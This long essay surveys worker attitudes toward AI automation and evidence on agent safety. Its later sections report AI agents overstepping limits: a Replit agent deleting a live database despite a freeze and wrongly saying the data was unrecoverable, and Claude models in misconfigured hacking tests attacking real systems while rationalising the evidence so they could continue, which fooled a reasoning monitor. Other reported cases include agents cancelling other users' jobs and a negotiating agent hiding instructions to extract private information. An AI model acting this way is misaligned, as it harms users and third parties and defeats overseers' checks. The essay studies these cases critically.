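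But those two zones contain 44 per cent of all the tasks. Start-ups that ignored workers' wishes would have put about 44 per cent of their matches there, so 41 per cent is slightly better than chance. Shao and colleagues found no significant difference between the zones in the number of companies per task. This suggests that start-ups pay little attention to workers' wishes about automation, which is a milder criticism than saying they work against those wishes.

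The matching also doesn't show whether a company's product would assist the people who do a task or replace them, because the language model only had to decide whether those people were the company's intended users. A program that helps graphic designers compare layouts would count as investment in the red-light zone, even if designers liked it. The method gives a tiny start-up the same weight as a very large one and leaves out what Google and Microsoft spend on agents.

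The workers' ratings are noisy as well. No more than about eight people rated the average task, and they often disagreed. After allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues estimated that differences between tasks accounted for a variance of 0.066 in the ratings, compared with 1.254 for everything else. With eight ratings per task, the share of the variation in average ratings that reflects real differences between tasks is about

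0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254/8) = 0.30.

Much of the rest is due to who happened to answer, so many tasks near a boundary are probably in the wrong zone. Such errors would make start-ups look evenly spread across the zones even if they favoured the tasks that workers want automated. Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 238 tasks that had clearer ratings and found similar shares in each zone. This supports the overall proportions, but it doesn't show that any particular task is in the right zone.

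There is better evidence that investment is narrow. The five occupations with the most matches were all in computing or business analysis. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26 per cent of use of Claude's chat website in early 2025. Shao and colleagues interpret this as unmet demand, though some of these occupations may employ few people. Chat assistants at the time also could not back up a website by themselves, so people who wanted that task automated had little reason to use them.

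### The optimism of heavy delegators

By 2026 many people had used agents that could do such chores. Anthropic launched its Economic Index Survey that April and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions with Claude, which let it compare what people said with how they worked.

The last question was what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half gave answers that Anthropic grouped under collaboration, and just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. About a third wanted the gains to be widely shared. The collaboration group is broad, since it includes people who hoped their careers would still matter or that new industries would create jobs. Still, these hopes resemble the wishes in Shao's survey, even though Anthropic's respondents were much more familiar with AI.

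Workers who delegated the largest share of their sessions were the most optimistic about their own work. They were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security and ability to find a new job over the next year, as well as the meaning, autonomy and human contact in their work. They were also more likely to believe AI had made their skills more valuable. If they are right, delegation can strengthen a worker's position, contrary to what Brynjolfsson feared.

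Selection could produce the same result, since enthusiasm about AI may lead people to delegate more. Anthropic tried to control for this by comparing people who had used Claude for similar lengths of time, and the result hardly changed. But length of use is a weak measure of enthusiasm and does not show how secure someone's job is. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that American employees who use AI are more likely to have good jobs already. If heavy delegators also tend to have better jobs than other users, they would have more reason for optimism however they used Claude.

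The survey also leaves out some of the people with the most to complain about. Anthropic excluded anyone who had fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June, the period it studied. For example, this would have excluded a copywriter who lost her clients to AI in April and stopped using Claude. Women made up only 12 per cent of the sample, and they delegated less than men in similar occupations. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4 per cent of American workers.

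The results were less positive in an earlier survey, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which found more concern about displacement among users who reported the largest gains in speed. The two surveys' findings are compatible, because people can work faster without handing over whole tasks, and can expect to do well themselves while fearing that others will lose their jobs.

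Respondents to the 2026 survey worried more about other people's jobs than their own. Only 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and 38 per cent of those, or about 4 per cent of all respondents, gave AI as a reason. Yet over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 per cent chance of losing their job. They were probably right that juniors are more at risk, but the payroll data suggest that juniors are affected mainly by reduced hiring rather than job losses.

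### Polls of workers and the public

Most American workers use AI much less than the people in Anthropic's survey. According to Gallup, 53 per cent of employees in August 2026 used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day. The most common uses are writing and research. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that only 16 per cent of users had AI automate tasks or processes, but 77 per cent of that group thought AI had made them more productive, compared with 68 per cent of those who used it to write or edit. Those who automate may have jobs that suit it, so others might not gain as much by doing the same.

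Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,106 workers in July about ten common tasks, such as analysing data and keeping records. AI usually helped with only part of a task. Even among people who design software, only 10 per cent had AI do all or nearly all of that work. Workers saved time on 53 per cent of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work, compared with 37 per cent where it only assisted.

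One in five workers said AI now did a task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Surveys that ask people only about their own tasks can miss how this affects the person who used to do the work. Suppose the online shop's programmer used to pay a freelancer to test each new version of the website, and now has an agent do it. She might tell a survey that AI helps her and that she enjoys working with it, but her answers would not show whether the freelancer wanted to keep the work.

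The wider public is uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a public-opinion research centre. In it, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting American workers, which are two of the critics' main concerns. But the poll had no questions about whether people preferred assistants or agents, or what they would give up for slower development.

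*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. These figures measure what people expect rather than what they want, but a company whose staff expect to hand over most of their own work has an obvious reason to build products for doing so, even if few of its customers have asked for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo made a similar point about the culture of Silicon Valley.

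### Why wishes and behaviour differ

These surveys give only limited support to the critics' complaint that investment is misdirected. Workers often want AI to take over chores while they keep the work they care about, and there is little sign that start-ups choose their projects accordingly. But workers also want a good deal of automation, so some of the demand for autonomous AI is real. Even a perfect match with workers' wishes would not settle the economic argument, because workers may be glad to lose a chore even if automating it saves almost nothing, and they may want to keep a task that a machine could do much more cheaply for customers.

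Use doesn't purely reflect what workers want either, because employers influence it. Gallup found that in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. In interviews at 58 companies, Anthropic found both automation imposed by management and experiments started by staff. Usage logs count employees who must use an agent as delegating, whether or not they would have chosen to.

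Even workers who choose freely may delegate more than they would like everyone to. Suppose each of ten programmers at a company can save five hours a week by using agents, but each one who does adds two percentage points to everyone's chance of redundancy. Any one of them might reasonably accept two points of risk for five free hours. If all ten do, each still gains five hours, but each one's risk rises by 20 points, and they might all prefer that nobody had started. The company's logs would record ten people choosing to delegate, while a survey might find that all ten want limits on delegation. An agreement with the employer about redundancies could resolve this conflict, but no programmer could secure one just by refusing to use agents.

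## Safety evidence: agent accidents and experiments on groups of agents

Agents can harm people who never chose to delegate work to them, such as customers whose records an agent deletes. Shneiderman predicted that highly automated products would be safer if they also gave people a high degree of control. Jordan expected systems that work well alone to fail when many of them interact. Accident reports are mainly relevant to Shneiderman's prediction, and experiments on groups of agents are relevant to Jordan's.

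### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it.

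The freeze and the instruction were only text for the agent to read, so it could still delete data. Replit had not separated the test database from the live one, so an agent working on an unfinished app could reach live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the two automatically, improve its tools for undoing changes, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Separating the databases makes this accident much less likely without requiring the user to approve anything.

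Press coverage emphasized the agent's statement that it had "panicked". That statement is poor evidence of what caused the mistake, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is right. The same agent had just given wrong information about whether the data could be recovered.

### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious accidents. In each, a Claude model was taking a hacking test that required it to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's computer. An outside company had built the tests. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet.

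| Model | What it did | Its reasoning or response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the test |
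| An internal research model | Broke into accounts at unrelated organisations | Stopped after concluding that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Had tried to abandon the task but could not |

Several controls were missing besides the barrier to the internet. The instructions did not specify which systems the model could attack. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards its products use to block hacking, as is usual in such tests. Nobody intervened during the runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

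Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the cases. At the time, the company thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It changed its mind after restarting Mythos 5 from points in the record and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. The internal research model's decision to stop may also have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

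A working barrier would have prevented these four accidents, but not every accident of this type. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

Anthropic has since tightened its monitoring, isolated its test systems better, set requirements for outside testers and added tests for this behaviour. METR is investigating independently. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

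Anthropic also checked whether its other controls would have caught the behaviour. Its new live monitors caught it reliably. Claude Code's filter for dangerous actions would have stopped two of the three main incidents. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated.

This is close to a test of Shneiderman's safety claim, since it compares the same actions with and without a control. It supports the view that a highly autonomous agent is safer with good controls. However, these controls are software, so the result provides little evidence about the human control that Shneiderman wanted. Anthropic also chose which controls to test after it knew what had gone wrong.

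### Why accident counts mislead

These accidents don't show that agents are less safe than copilots, because that comparison also requires knowing how much people use each product. For example, if reporters found 50 accidents in ten million agent tasks and ten in one million copilot tasks, agents would have five times as many accidents but half the accident rate.

Even when a company has complete records, the accident rate it calculates depends on which records it counts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as severe, so the four incidents amount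 to one in 120 million records. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the larger search included many records in which such an accident was hardly possible.

Copilot accidents are also harder to recognise than agent accidents. If a programmer accepts a suggested line of code that later exposes customers' data, the company will probably record it as her mistake, whereas an agent that deletes a database by itself makes the news.

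Incident databases add errors of their own. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, includes an AI-written note that the deletion led to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data. A researcher who used such notes to rank accidents by severity would have ranked this one too high.

A fair comparison would give similar tasks to people using copilots and people using agents, then measure the harm per completed task. Baumann and colleagues found that vibe-coded work had about three times as many new security weaknesses per line as work shared with an agent. This is closer to a fair comparison than any list of accidents, though the programmers chose how to work.

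### The case for keeping some control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argued that the more control people give up, the more risk they face. They described five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a program only displays a model's output. Further up, the model chooses which of several functions to run and, higher still, which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set.

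Mitchell and colleagues then considered how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and security. When a model that only answers questions makes a mistake, it gives someone a wrong answer, but a model that acts can also take further steps based on the mistake. An agent with access to a bank account can make purchases, but it can also empty the account. They accepted that greater autonomy can have benefits, such as efficiency and help for disabled people. But they saw no clear benefit in the highest level of autonomy that would justify its risks, and recommended semi-autonomous systems that people can override.

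Their evidence consisted of earlier research, product descriptions, news and industry surveys. It supports a list of ways autonomy can cause harm, but it does not show how often the harm occurs or how steeply it rises with autonomy. Their top level of autonomy is also hard to apply. Claude Code and GitHub's background agent both write and run new code, which would put them at the top, but usually within limits on what they can access. If those limits make them semi-autonomous, the paper's objection does not cover most current coding agents; otherwise, it covers a type of product that millions of programmers now use.

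Requiring people to approve every step is one way to carry out Mitchell and colleagues' proposal, but they did not call for it. The common objection that people will approve steps without paying attention applies to that method. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged the underlying problem, noting that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is usually right.

Experiments on older kinds of automation support the reply. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to alert them, they missed events that people without it noticed. They also followed its wrong recommendations even when their other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Monitoring a flight differs from reviewing code, but both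 require a person to stay alert for rare failures. The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues also support the reply. When the AI was better than the person, having a person make the final decision usually made the result worse.

Asking people to approve fewer actions might therefore make them safer. In Anthropic's sample of agents that other companies had built, about eight actions in a thousand appeared irreversible. A person who approves everything would see around 124 reversible actions for every irreversible one. Suppose this tires her, and she stops half of the harmful irreversible actions. If software showed her only the actions it flagged as irreversible, she might stop 90 per cent of the harmful ones she saw. She would then do better as long as the software flagged more than 56 per cent of the harmful irreversible actions (0.5 divided by 0.9). Both success rates are invented,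 and the result depends on how quickly attention fades, which someone would have to measure with agents' real work.

A reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite a night in 1980 when American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing the report with other warning systems. A programmer who reads only the agent's summary has no independent evidence to check it against. Anthropic's monitor had a similar problem when it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning.

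### Jordan's argument, restated

In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), Jordan applied his earlier view to language models. He argued that a language model is a collective product because it combines the contributions of a vast number of writers. He thought it could be compared to a culture as reasonably as to a person.

Jordan's *An Alternative View on AI* (2024) described intelligence as belonging to the whole system as much as to the people or computers in it. A year later, he again treated markets as a form of intelligence, with more emphasis on how they reduce uncertainty. He wanted engineers to design prices, contracts and incentives along with the algorithms, and to treat the welfare of the people involved as part of the design.

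In one of the paper's examples, a mouse learns that the left branch of a maze has twice as much food as the right. A mouse on its own would get the most food by always going left, but real mice go left only about two-thirds of the time. This is worse for a lone mouse but better for a group. Suppose the left branch has food for six mice and the right has food for three. If nine mice all go left, they share six meals and leave three uneaten. If six go left and three go right, each gets a meal.

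### When agents all choose alike

AI agents may be especially prone to this problem because thousands of them can be copies of one model. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents on a task similar to Jordan's maze. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents sent requests to resource A and at least two sent requests to resource B.

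In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their instructions. With one of the models tested, 17 of the 24 groups sent every request to A and completed six jobs. The other seven groups sent almost none to A and completed between two and four. When the agents within each group saw different numbers, the total share of requests that went to A hardly changed, but nine groups completed all eight jobs. The agents were equally capable in both conditions, and the groups did better because their members were less alike.

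*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) comes even closer to Jordan's airport app. Agents that received the same traffic warning tended to react in the same way, which left a road underused. People's reactions varied more, and their traffic stayed close to balanced. The variety plausibly explains the better result, although the experiment did not isolate its effect. In one set of mixed groups, people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and agents' journeys 80, so most of the delay would have fallen on the agents' users.

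### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Agents can also fail together when they share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, all running on the same model. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The two goals conflict because catching 95 per cent of cases requires treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The budget covers treatment for no more than 14 patients, so staying within it leaves at least half of the sepsis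 cases untreated.

Teams usually chose the cheaper option in this trade-off. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means it missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, five for Opus 4.1, and one for Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On another task, building a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Knowing how a model behaves alone, or even how a team of its copies does on one task, is therefore not enough to predict how the team will do on another.

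Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in a team were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer dangerous results. When they found one, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to leave it to another agent or explain it away. Across all the models, agents working alone did 24 points better than agents working in the team. The gap fell to four points after allowing for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

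The agents' behaviour was not unreasonable, since they were following instructions by staying within their assignments, and users would not want every agent to rewrite other agents' work. But the manager agent had assigned eight parts of the program without making any agent responsible for the safety of the whole program.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models a little. The best remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager agent write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. A similar arrangement worked best for teams writing consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

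These experiments cover only Claude models, and a Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from their records. Srinivasan and colleagues also treated the single agent's choice as the correct one. That assumption is easy to accept when a missed case is fatal, but a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree. The finding that a team of identical agents chooses differently from a single agent does not depend on which choice is better.

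### Separate users, shared resources

Agents belonging to different people face a harder problem, because their users want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for releasing code, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordering food or booking a trip.

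Separate agents usually did worse, even when they could send each other messages. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | Separate agents | One agent for everyone | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | A lead agent with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first |
| Code releases | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
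| Clinic | 71% of patients handled successfully | 84% | Instructions to book the same day and act on information from other callers |
| Group orders | Honoured a user's special request about half as often | About twice as often | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages |

The failures had different causes. In the computing-budget experiment, a larger share of agents did nothing as the teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of 16. Some other companies' models instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, several times in each run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, which shows that a group's total output can hide harm to individual users.

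In the group orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for the agent to read it before ordering. Adding a lead agent did not help with these orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed with Opus 5, about 46 per cent succeeded without any change, and 73 per cent did when the software required the agent to read its messages before ordering. This control is built into the shared system and needs no human approval.

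In the computing budget experiment, separate Sonnet 5 agents achieved 12 per cent of the best possible value, against 32 per cent for one Sonnet 5 agent serving everyone. Opus 5 did much better in both arrangements, but the gap between the arrangements grew from 20 to 34 percentage points, as Jordan's view would predict.

The clinic results fit his view less well. Opus 5's separate agents often left an urgent patient unbooked, even when one of them had all the necessary information, because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment. After the researchers told them to be stricter about booking, the agents succeeded 95 per cent of the time and beat the single agent, which had not received those instructions. Much of what looked like poor coordination therefore seems to have come from how each agent made decisions. Opus 5's agents also did better when they could not message each other.

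The comparison is also awkward for Jordan, who admires markets because they work without a central planner. The arrangement that usually did best was a central planner, one agent that knew what everyone wanted. Paliskara and colleagues found the problem Jordan expected, but they did not test a market, the solution he prefers, because they did not give the agents prices or let them buy and sell their places in the queue.

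### Agents that trade for people

Anthropic has tested small markets of agents with its own staff. In *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Each employee's agent then tried to trade for a better book on a virtual trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books themselves so that Anthropic could check how well the agents judged their taste in books.

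The agent and its user agreed on which of any two of the ten books was better 61 per cent of the time. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would have got 50 per cent. The agents traded well, but the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Jordan's markets depend on people using knowledge that only they have. A person who delegates the trading has to pass that knowledge to the agent first, and making the agent a better negotiator would not help with this.

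The agents' negotiating ability still mattered. When Anthropic reran the markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, adds that agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted a book their user liked less so that everyone would get one. That is good behaviour only if the user agreed to be generous.

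An earlier experiment, Anthropic's Project Deal, had agents buy and sell employees' belongings for real money. In two of its four simultaneous markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting a much smaller model instead. The Decoder reports that the stronger model got better deals and that people with the weaker one did not notice. Such a market could favor whoever can pay for the best agent, and the people who lost out would not know to complain. Better models would not remove this problem unless everyone had them.

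Agents may also attack each other. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the meta-analyses of people working with AI, has run more than 180,000 negotiations between agents over matters such as employment contracts and leases. According to 凤凰网, one agent hid instructions in its messages to try to trick its opponent into revealing private information.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) proposed designing markets for AI agents before such markets emerge unplanned. They suggested using auctions to allocate resources fairly, and warned that problems in an agent market could spread to the ordinary economy if nothing separated the two. This is the kind of engineering Jordan asked for, but it remains a proposal.

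### Between agents or within them

The experiments support the testable part of Jordan's prediction. Agents that can do a task alone often do it worse in groups, and using a more capable model does not reliably fix this. Outside the laboratory, Paliskara and colleagues cite two cases from 2026 in which groups of agents caused serious harm, one involving the AI company Hugging Face and the other a public wiki.

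But the worst accident in Anthropic's assessment involved a single agent that ignored evidence about its own situation. Anthropic found no coordination with other agents in any of the four cases. A better market or a clearer division of labour would not have helped. Hard problems arise within agents as well as between them, so Jordan was right to draw attention to interaction but wrong if he meant that most of the difficulty would lie there.

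The two kinds of problem are also harder to separate than he suggests. Developers mostly train and test models as single agents working for one user. Training each model to notice when no agent is responsible for a shared task, or to vary its choices when many copies face the same decision, might prevent some failures between agents.

Preventing other failures requires someone with authority over the whole group. A company that owns all nine agents can easily appoint a safety lead. Nobody can appoint one for thousands of drivers' agents choosing a road, or for strangers' agents bargaining over a lease, so the rules have to come from whoever runs the road or the marketplace, or from the law.
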